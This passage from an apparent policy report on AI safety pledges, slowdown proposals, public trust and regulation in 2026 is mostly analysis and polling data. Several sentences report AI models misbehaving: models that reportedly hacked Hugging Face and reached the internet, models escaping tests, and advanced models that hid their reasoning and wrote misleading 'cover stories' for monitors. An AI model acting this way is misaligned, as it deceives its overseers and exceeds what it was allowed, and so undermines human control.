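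For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he thought a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. He thought getting rival powers to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

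None of this was a pause. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The essay didn't specify how much companies should slow down, so it was hard to check whether the leaders who endorsed it kept their word.

They also disagreed about what they could do without the government. Amodei thought some useful kinds of coordination would be legally difficult because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Both can be right, since a company may slow down on its own, but an agreement with its rivals to slow down together could be illegal.

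### The November statement against Anthropic

Two months after the endorsements, campaigners criticised Anthropic, the company that had started them. The Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, released the same day, accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. It also says the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public.

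The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the organisation had signed the statement. Tegmark also signed, as did Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who is best known for arguing that AI should develop faster. The statement does not ask for a pause, which people with such different views could hardly have agreed on.

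The charge that safety pledges were quietly weakened is the easiest to check. The pledges were weakened, but only some of the changes were quiet. Anthropic added the competitor clause in a footnote in October 2024, but it openly announced the rewrite of February 2026.

Twelve days after the critics published their statement, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model. The training had been due to start in November, so Anthropic may well have decided on the delay before the statement appeared. Amodei did not mention the critics as a reason.

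### Amodei's proposals for a law

Amodei announced the delay in a second essay, which turned the September plan into an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, sets out its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess the risks every time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
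2. The government or licensed testers examine models and can block both releases and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
4. Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Capability thresholds block training or release unless safety and security have improved to match.

The fifth principle resembles the old pause clause, but a regulator would enforce it and a company could not remove it by amending its own policy. Amodei also wants states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, he adds that obeying the new law should not protect companies from being sued for harm they cause through carelessness. Both positions weaken the charge of regulatory capture, because a company trying to shield itself would normally ask for the opposite.

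Only the fourth principle is new. Anthropic waits 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) linked this gap to pressure from investors to keep up with rivals. Amodei called the shorter wait an experiment and said the company might lengthen it. During the wait, Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work.

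The mathematician Olle Häggström found this hopelessly inadequate. He had compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he wrote that he should have said 85, not 50. As an optimistic illustration, he supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off.

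On that assumption, Anthropic's waits would add up to 6 × 14, or 84 days. The legal version's waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months. In September Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two" for alignment research. The legal version could provide about the lower end of that, and Anthropic's own version less than three months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers can keep working with older models while they wait.

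Six of the longer waits, at 60 to 90 days each, could use up American companies' entire lead over China, which Amodei puts at six to twelve months at most, according to Parekh. Amodei had written in September that the companies could not safely slow down by more than that lead. He proposes slowing China as well, through tighter controls on chip exports and, if possible, an agreement. The full proposal therefore depends on help from two governments, unlike the 14-day version, which needs nobody's permission.

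### Conditions that can be checked

| Call | Who must act | How others could check | When it starts and ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 letter | All labs, or else governments | "Verifiable", but no method given | At once, for at least six months |
| October 2025 statement | Nobody named | Not stated | At once, until scientists agree and the public supports it |
| July 2026 letter | US government, with other countries | Tools still to be developed | Not stated |
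| September 2026 essay | Anthropic first, then other companies and governments | Evaluators inside each company | Evaluators at once, no dates for slowing down |
| Wait proposed for law | Companies at or near the frontier | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators | After training a much stronger model, for perhaps 60 to 90 days |
| Anthropic's own wait | Anthropic | Evaluators inside the company | After training a model that advances the frontier, for 14 days |

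The later calls are easier to check, mainly because they require less. The 2023 letter called for every important developer to stop together, so any company could cite the others as a reason to continue. Anthropic's wait doesn't depend on what its rivals do, so the company would break its word if it used a new frontier model for capabilities research on the tenth day.

Even so, Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety research. If engineers used a new model in its first week to fix software that monitors training runs, and the fix also made the runs faster, they could honestly call it safety work. The wait also begins only after training, and the wording does not rule out using a nearly finished version before training ends.

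Outsiders would need someone inside the company to notice any of this, so the evaluators matter more than the length of the wait. Amodei modelled them on the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, and that the evaluators have no similar backing. They can report what they see, but the report can only embarrass the company. If Amodei's second principle became law, it would fill this gap by letting testers block a model.

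Evaluators are also the part of the September plan that companies have acted on. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with them, as it promised, and the White House accord later that month included a similar role for outsiders. It is fair to give his essay some credit for that, since he publicly proposed the arrangement and Altman said the same week that OpenAI would adopt it.

The record on slowing down is thinner. Anthropic partly met Sacks's challenge by delaying its next model without a law or an incident forcing it to, although it took eleven weeks to do so. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that the company paused general releases of new frontier models until its tools for catching misuse improve. OpenAI stopped training for 11 days in September, but only after one of its models had reached the internet, so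 that pause provides little evidence about whether Altman's endorsement changed anything.

Google DeepMind seems to have changed course least. Constantin notes that on 29 November, the day before Amodei's second essay, the company credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. This does not contradict what Hassabis wrote, because he had endorsed only a direction. But self-improvement was the first of the two dangers that had led Amodei to call for a slowdown, and DeepMind was presenting it as an achievement eleven weeks after Hassabis agreed with Amodei.

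## What the episodes did to trust

The evidence that these missed deadlines and weakened promises cost AI companies and campaigners some trust depends heavily on whose trust is considered.

### The public

The most useful long series comes from Bentley University and Gallup, which have surveyed American adults since 2023. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) gives the question as "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" Bentley-Gallup reports that the first round covered 5,458 adults from a web panel on 8–15 May 2023. The latest results are in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

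| Share of US adults who | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 21% | 31% | 27% |
| Think AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| Expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs | 75% | 73% | 79% |

Trust rose between 2023 and 2025, although OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team and several companies missed the Seoul deadline in those years. It fell slightly in 2026, the year Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, but the details suggest other causes. Trust fell especially steeply among people under 30, from 30 to 20 percent, while the share of that group who expect AI to cut jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent. Young adults' worry about finding work probably explains more of the decline than the text of a safety policy does. The survey question also covers every business that uses AI, so a bank's bad chatbot could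 lower the score as easily as an AI developer's actions could.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey released on 30 September, measured trust in the leaders of AI companies more directly. Only 3 percent of Americans had a lot of trust in them, 21 percent had some, 29 percent had not so much, and 45 percent had none. Trust was very low, but a single survey can't show that it fell.

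In September, 53 percent of respondents to the same poll thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Between those months, OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face and several insiders had warned publicly of human extinction. If those events barely changed people's answers, an amendment to a safety framework is unlikely to have changed them much.

Support for regulation is high and seems to be growing. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Democratic-aligned polling group Navigator Research, found that 66 percent of respondents wanted more regulation of AI, up from 60 percent in December 2025. Among Republicans, 61 percent did. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. An AP-NORC survey, reported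 in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), found little confidence in either political party to manage AI. Navigator's respondents most trusted independent experts from outside government and the industry to regulate it.

Most people do not want to stop AI altogether. When Quinnipiac offered respondents four options for what American companies should do, 47 percent chose to slow down and 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a similar preference for slowing over stopping.

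None of these surveys separates the effect of broken pledges on trust from the effects of incidents, job fears or politics. A better test would copy Tomz's experiments on leaders who make threats and drop them. Half the respondents would read about a company that promised to pause and later withdrew the promise, and the other half about a company that never promised anything. Comparing the two groups' trust would show how much the broken promise reduced it. Until somebody runs such an experiment, the claim that broken pledges damaged public trust is plausible but unmeasured.

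### Employees and the safety community

Employees are much better placed to see whether a company keeps its word. The evidence about their views comes from resignations, public statements and anonymous interviews, so it shows what some of them think but not how many agree.

OpenAI's superalignment team is still the clearest link between a broken pledge and lost trust. Jan Leike complained when he left, and Tech Brew adds that the New Yorker later reported the team received only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, not the promised 20 percent.

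The resignations of 2026 had more to do with the danger of the technology and the race to build it. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his charge that the companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. According to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Axios, 2026), he quit because models were becoming harder to monitor while the pressure to win was growing. He forfeited his shares about ten weeks before Anthropic went public, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as self-promotion but doesn't make his forecast right.

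Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at the company. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but lacked a plan to make superintelligence safe. He trusts the company's intentions more than its ability to carry them out. A broken promise would mainly damage trust in its intentions, but much of what worried staff in 2026 concerned its ability.

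Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every leading developer to spend too little on safety. He thinks it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as serious as the Hugging Face attack. He was moving to METR, and wanted companies to write frameworks that meet minimum standards and to let outsiders check whether they follow them. His position implies that companies' word is not enough, though he stresses that he is not singling out one company.

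David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in early October bears more directly on promises. Robinson led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese financial news article relaying his essay in The Atlantic. He wrote that the company's culture was broken and argued that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error. In a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he warned that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as models become more capable. He said that in three and a half years he had not met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

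His essay's account of another failure, soon after the Hugging Face attack, is more damaging than the general complaint. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the training run. OpenAI's August rules gave them 30 minutes to dismiss a top-priority alert. If this alert had top priority, OpenAI broke a promise it had made only weeks earlier. The public learned of the delay from someone who had quit.

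Departures are easy to over-interpret. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026, two weeks before the company published version 3.0 of its policy. He did not give a reason for leaving. In his letter, quoted by CNN (2026), he wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", which sounds like a comment on the policy rewrite but may not be one. People also joined AI organizations. The day after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and the committee with final approval over safety decisions. He had warned of a serious near-term risk of losing control of AI, and evidently still thought he could do something about it from inside.

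Yoshua Bengio no longer recommends that researchers who truly prioritise safety work at the frontier companies. In an open letter published on 8 October (Bengio, 2026), he told them to leave. He argues that their safety work does not slow the race enough and sometimes gives way to making the next model easier to ship. He had heard Sam Altman and Dario Amodei give speeches much like his own at the UN Security Council, and thought their actions did not match their words. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time.

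Bengio welcomed the companies' Seoul promise in 2024, so his letter marks a change in how he treats their commitments. However, he blames the race and recent incidents, not any particular broken pledge. He also has an interest in where safety researchers work, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that wants to hire them. He concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, which is the best argument for staying. If everyone who takes his advice to leave would have objected to a dropped pledge, the companies will find it easier to drop the next one.

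*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is the broadest account of staff opinion and draws on more than two dozen sources. Many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Sources said the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover stories" for the people monitoring them. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop.

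Staff with direct knowledge of the risks also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. This fear concerns credibility in the strict sense, because they doubt that their leaders would hold back a valuable model when it mattered. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and six days later it announced its delay. The sources are anonymous, and people with strong fears are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article cannot show how common this doubt is.

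The dispute over version 3.0 showed that some safety researchers outside the companies felt misled by Anthropic's change of policy. This is the best evidence that loosening a pledge made people trust a company less, but it comes from a small group who had read the pledge closely and wanted it kept.

### Investors and customers

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 gave investors a chance to punish the company. By then it had withdrawn its pause commitment, and its critics had just published their statement against it. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

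Investors still bought the shares, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares were priced at $83 and closed their first day at just over $97. American share indexes were at seven-month lows that day, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) puts the company's value after the first day at $1.75 trillion.

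That was less than the $2 trillion that many had expected in September. Investors had more obvious worries than lost trust, including the industry's debts and the scandal at Nvidia, so the gap may not be a penalty for broken commitments. Nobody can know what the shares would have sold for if Anthropic had kept its pause clause, and it might well have been less.

In September, four companies backed Amodei's call to slow down, and share prices around the world dipped the following Monday, according to Olson (2026) in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*. But Anthropic's shares rose after it announced an actual delay in November. The two reactions don't establish a rule, but neither suggests that markets punish companies for weak safety promises.

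There is even less evidence about customers. Tangermann reports that Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, but that was before it dropped its pause commitment. Olson describes American businesses turning to open models, many of them Chinese, to save money and protect themselves from frontier companies that might become competitors. So these customers distrust AI developers in one sense, but because they are worried about their own business.

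### Why officials doubted the September proposals

Olson's article appeared three days after the heads of the leading companies called for slower development. Olson mainly argues that distrust would prevent quick action, but Olson's reasons have surprisingly little to do with broken promises.

Officials and investors suspected the companies' motives. David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. The investor Gavin Baker accepted that Amodei was sincere but pointed out that the proposed rules would also be good for Anthropic's business. Many people found it hard to reconcile Anthropic's description of its product as a possible threat to humanity with its imminent plan to raise a huge sum from the stock market.

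The suspicion extended to safety organisations. Some employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, accept free use of the companies' models for research, or take money from funders focused on extinction risk. Competitors therefore doubted that METR, which Anthropic had suggested as an outside evaluator, would be independent of Anthropic.

Keeping every promise would not have answered most of these objections. Someone who thinks a safety rule is a trick to keep out competitors will not be reassured when the company follows all its own safety rules. It might have helped with people who were undecided, but Olson relies mostly on public statements by prominent critics and does not say how many undecided people there were.

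### Warnings that carried dates

People who warn about AI can also lose credibility. They have given several different kinds of warning, which critics often lump together when they complain that these people have been predicting disaster for years and it has not arrived.

Critics have cited GPT-2 longer than any other example. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model, which could write passable paragraphs, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for spam, fake news and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, and by then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had said only that misuse was possible, and had called the delay an experiment. But the delay can hardly have averted a disaster, because none followed once anyone could download the full model. OpenAI was too worried about GPT-2,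 even if the same worry suited later models better.

The 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause is harder to score because it did not predict a specific harm by a specific date. Six months passed without a pause or a catastrophe, so the pause was not needed to survive that period, but few signatories had claimed it was. The signatories argued that companies were building systems they could not reliably control, and that argument looks stronger since the escapes of 2026.

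Some forecasts were wrong. For example, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was only months from runaway self-improvement.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group that included the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, described AI systems automating research and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group called that timeline plausible, but their median estimates were somewhat later, and by November 2025 Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030". Forecasters should revise their dates openly when progress looks slower, and 2027 has not begun, though critics treated the revision as a retreat. The title was a mistake, because most people will remember the year in it better than a probability distribution in the text.

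Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet is also unresolved, because the 6 to 12 months he gave end between March and September 2027.

| Warning | Period it covered | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | None stated | Feared misuse did not follow the full release |
| Six-month letter, 2023 | None stated | Cannot expire, since it set no date for harm |
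| Runaway self-improvement at OpenAI, 2023 | Months | Failed |
| Superintelligence in *AI 2027*, 2025 | By the end of 2027 | Open, and its lead author expected it later |
| Agents taking over the internet, 2026 | March to September 2027 | Open |
| Bengio on the risk of extinction, 2025 | By 2035 | Open |
| Hubinger on extinction, above 10 percent, 2026 | By 2036 | Open |

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reported Bengio's warning. It and Hubinger's share a property that frustrates their critics, which is that a quiet decade would hardly count against them. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Hubinger is right, with a 10 percent chance of extinction over the decade, or that the true chance is 0.1 percent. If humanity survives, the observer's confidence in Hubinger should fall only from 50 to about 47 percent,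 because he too expected survival. If he had put the chance at 90 percent, confidence would fall to about 9 percent:

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

A modest probability is therefore the honest way to express uncertainty, but it also carries little risk to the forecaster's reputation. Forecasters can fix this by adding shorter-term predictions that could prove wrong, such as how often models will escape from tests next year.

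### When false alarms lower trust

Research on disaster warnings gives some idea of what happens when the public hears alarms that come to nothing. People may stop responding, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect, but the findings are mixed.

The strongest evidence for the effect concerns tornadoes. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared parts of the United States with different false alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people than otherwise expected. The obvious interpretation is that residents had learned to ignore the sirens.

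Other studies found little or no effect. Dow and Cutter's *Crying Wolf* (1998) examined South Carolina after two hurricanes in one summer threatened the state but struck North Carolina instead. The first false alarm had little influence on whether people evacuated for the second storm. In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found that the actual false-alarm rate in a person's county predicted neither their estimate of that rate nor whether they would take shelter.

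These results can be reconciled if a false alarm matters only when people notice it and hold it against the forecaster. South Carolinians could watch the hurricane hit the next state, so they had good reason to think the warning had been sensible. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), participants used temperature forecasts to decide whether to salt a town's roads. False alarms made them somewhat less willing to follow advice. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not help much, but telling participants the probability of freezing did.

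AI warnings differ from weather warnings in ways that mostly make trust harder to keep. A coastal resident hears many hurricane warnings and sees how each turns out, whereas most warnings about AI catastrophe take years to resolve. Acting on them could also mean a long pause in AI development that costs companies billions, while a family that evacuates loses a few days. And people suspect AI companies of calling their products dangerous to advertise them, a suspicion the weather service doesn't face. Coxon anticipated this in a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), writing that the fear was "not a marketing stunt".

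So far, unfulfilled warnings do not seem to have made the public stop paying attention. In September 2026, 73 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why news of Coxon's resignation spread so widely when he was repeating what others had said for years. The most likely reasons are that it followed a real attack by AI agents and that senior people still working at Anthropic agreed with him in public. Both gave people a better reason to believe the warning than another open letter would have.

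The difficult case will be a warning that people acted on. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that could not handle dates after 1999, and very little broke. Many people concluded that the danger had been invented, but engineers replied that the repairs had worked. Countries that had prepared much less also had few serious failures, which suggests the danger was real but some of the spending was unnecessary.

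Amodei's warning could end in the same argument. If no swarm of agents has taken over the internet by September 2027, he could credit the security work that companies did after the summer of 2026, and his critics could answer that there was never anything to prevent. Evaluators might settle the dispute by giving the models of 2027 a sealed copy of ordinary internet systems and checking whether they could spread through it without the new safeguards. If they couldn't, the forecast was wrong, but if they could and the safeguards stopped them, the companies did prevent something.

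## What the episodes did to cooperation, and the turn to outside checks

A company considering a slowdown wants to know whether its competitors will slow down too. Broken pledges could therefore damage cooperation between rivals even if customers and investors ignore them.

### A game of pacing and racing

Suppose two companies must each choose to pace or to race without seeing the other's choice. If both pace, they have time to make their models safe, and each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. A company that paces alone falls behind and gets 0. Its rival gets 3, because it wins the market but has to manage a dangerous technology in a hurry.

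Each company here would rather pace if it expects the other to pace, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. If the rival paces with probability p, pacing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Pacing is the better choice only if 4p is greater than p + 2, so p must be above two thirds.

In the earlier belief-updating example, an observer began 70 percent sure that a company was committed. Now suppose the observer is a rival, and that committed companies pace their development while all others race ahead.

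| Rival's belief that the company will pace | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Rival's best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70%, before any loosening | 2.80 | 2.70 | Pace |
| 64%, after a loosening under real pressure | 2.56 | 2.64 | Race |
| 37%, after a loosening without special pressure | 1.48 | 2.37 | Race |

A company that loosens its pledge with a good excuse keeps most of its reputation, but cooperation still ends. The company can predict that its rival will now race, so it has reason to race too, even if it would have preferred a slower pace.

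This result depends on the rival starting close to the two-thirds line. A rival that started out 95 percent sure would still be 83 percent sure after a loosening without special pressure, and would keep pacing.

The model also leaves out things that matter in practice. There are more than two companies, and a single company that races may be enough to end the arrangement. If a company has four rivals and each independently has a 90 percent chance of pacing, the chance that all four do is only about 66 percent, just below the threshold. Companies may also disagree about the payoffs. One that thinks the danger is small might value winning the race at 5 instead of 3, and would race however much it trusted the others.

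Most importantly, companies choose repeatedly and can react to what they see. Suppose outside inspectors would catch a racing rival early, so that a company pacing alone gets 1 instead of 0. Pacing is then the better choice whenever p is above one half, so a belief of 64 percent is enough. Inspection can therefore restore cooperation without making anyone more trusting, though it would not help if the belief were 37 percent.

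### Did loosening spread?

The order of events is consistent with companies weakening their commitments in response to one another. Anthropic added its competitor clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind made its hold optional in February 2025, and OpenAI added a competitor clause in April 2025. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta published weaker stopping rules in April 2026, and xAI replaced its numerical limit with judgement in June 2026.

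The companies' stated reasons fit a chain reaction less well. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic complained about how fast competitors were moving, not about how they had rewritten their policies. When outsiders challenged particular releases by OpenAI, Google and xAI, none of the companies' defences depended on what a rival had done. OpenAI's competitor clause did refer to rivals, but it concerned what they might release in future.

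Shared commercial pressure explains the pattern at least as well. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024, before any of these changes, that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that the investors and computing providers who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. If so, companies would loosen their policies as their models became more capable, whether or not a competitor did so first. Anthropic was also discussing something like version 3.0 internally at least three months before OpenAI added its clause, so OpenAI's change cannot have started that discussion.

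Shared pressure was probably the main reason companies loosened their safety rules, though each loosening may have made the next one easier to defend. The evidence cannot rule out a larger role for imitation, because a company has little reason to admit that it copied a competitor.

Some cooperation also continued. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The pilot continued after Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment eight days in. In September, after Dario Amodei promised to let evaluators into Anthropic, Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI the same day, so companies can copy stricter commitments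 too.

However, letting in an evaluator burdens a company much less than slowing down does, and a company can do it safely even if its rivals do not. The game models joint slowdowns, and the companies had never had a joint slowdown that a broken pledge could end. At most, the loosenings could have made a future one harder to arrange.

### The United States and China

Verification is hardest between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. By mid-September 2026, worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The United States then announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

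The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Without a text, the two governments could sincerely disagree about what they had promised.

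Compliance with even a detailed text would be hard to check. Satellites can count missile silos and photograph data centers, but they can't show whether the chips inside are running a model for customers or training the next one. If both governments promised to stop AI systems from doing AI research unsupervised, each would have to guess whether the other was complying. An incident channel helps prevent misunderstandings after an accident, but it carries only what a government chooses to report.

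*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports one partial solution, Elon Musk's proposal that the main American developers and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" let rivals test their models before release. Competitors have good reason to look for faults. But the tests would cover only models that are ready for sale, and a country that wanted to race could keep its best models internal. Companies would also be showing valuable work to the people most likely to copy it.

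### Making companies follow their own frameworks

In the United States and Europe, governments can replace some of this trust with law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and the EU's code of practice sets similar duties for companies that sign it. A company that ignores its own framework can now face a penalty as well as embarrassment.

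The penalty under SB 53 is small, at most $1 million per violation. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue rate in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion, which is about $1 million every half hour.

More seriously, these laws give companies a reason to promise less. If the law punishes a company for breaking its framework but lets the company decide what goes in it, every specific promise adds a legal risk. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, and Anthropic removed the pause commitment from that policy less than two months after the law took effect.

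An auditor would not solve this, since a company can easily pass an audit against a document that requires very little. Gallagher compares the situation with accounting, where an expert body writes the standards for company accounts and a federal regulator oversees that body. The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended SB 53's lack of detailed requirements, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know what the best standards are. That is a good reason to keep technical tests out of a statute, but it doesn't justify letting each company write its own, because an expert body could update common standards as the tests improve.

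The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices does not depend on a safety framework. Those practices include claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and it reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

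This power could cover promises that SB 53 does not, such as a chief executive's public statement or a policy the company calls voluntary. If a company advertised that it monitored every training run but its records showed that it monitored half of them, the FTC could treat that as deception. It would have a much weaker case against a company that openly announced it would no longer monitor every run. The inquiry may also make company lawyers more cautious about what executives promise, a drawback it shares with SB 53. The FTC has not announced any findings.

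### Three bills in Congress

Congress could remove the incentive by setting the standards itself or giving the job to a regulator. In mid-September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators didn't expect Kennedy's forthcoming bill, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence or Josh Hawley's safety bill to advance.

By 4 December there were three more comprehensive proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how much they leave to companies:

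- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent organisations, but a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before any use, internal or external. Models would have to meet standards set by the government, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

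The SAFE AI Act is the only one that deals directly with pacing. Under it, a federal AI office could limit the growth of companies' model capabilities or the resources they put into development. The office could also require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. In the game, these rules would make racing illegal for American companies, so they would no longer need to guess what other American companies would do.

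It is also the only one of the three with a Republican backer, but one is far from enough to pass it. Most of its requirements would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would not have to meet them until July 2028, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

OpenAI supported the original, bipartisan version of FRONTIER in September. Anthropic's position is less clear. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous model even harder. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly called for a regulator that could stop both releases and internal training. The easiest way to tell which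 position Anthropic holds is to see which bills its lobbyists support in 2027.

### Evaluators inside the companies

For now, most outside checks depend on voluntary agreements with companies, but these agreements have improved quickly. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about it (METR, 2026). By November, both OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let evaluators work inside the company and publish their own conclusions.

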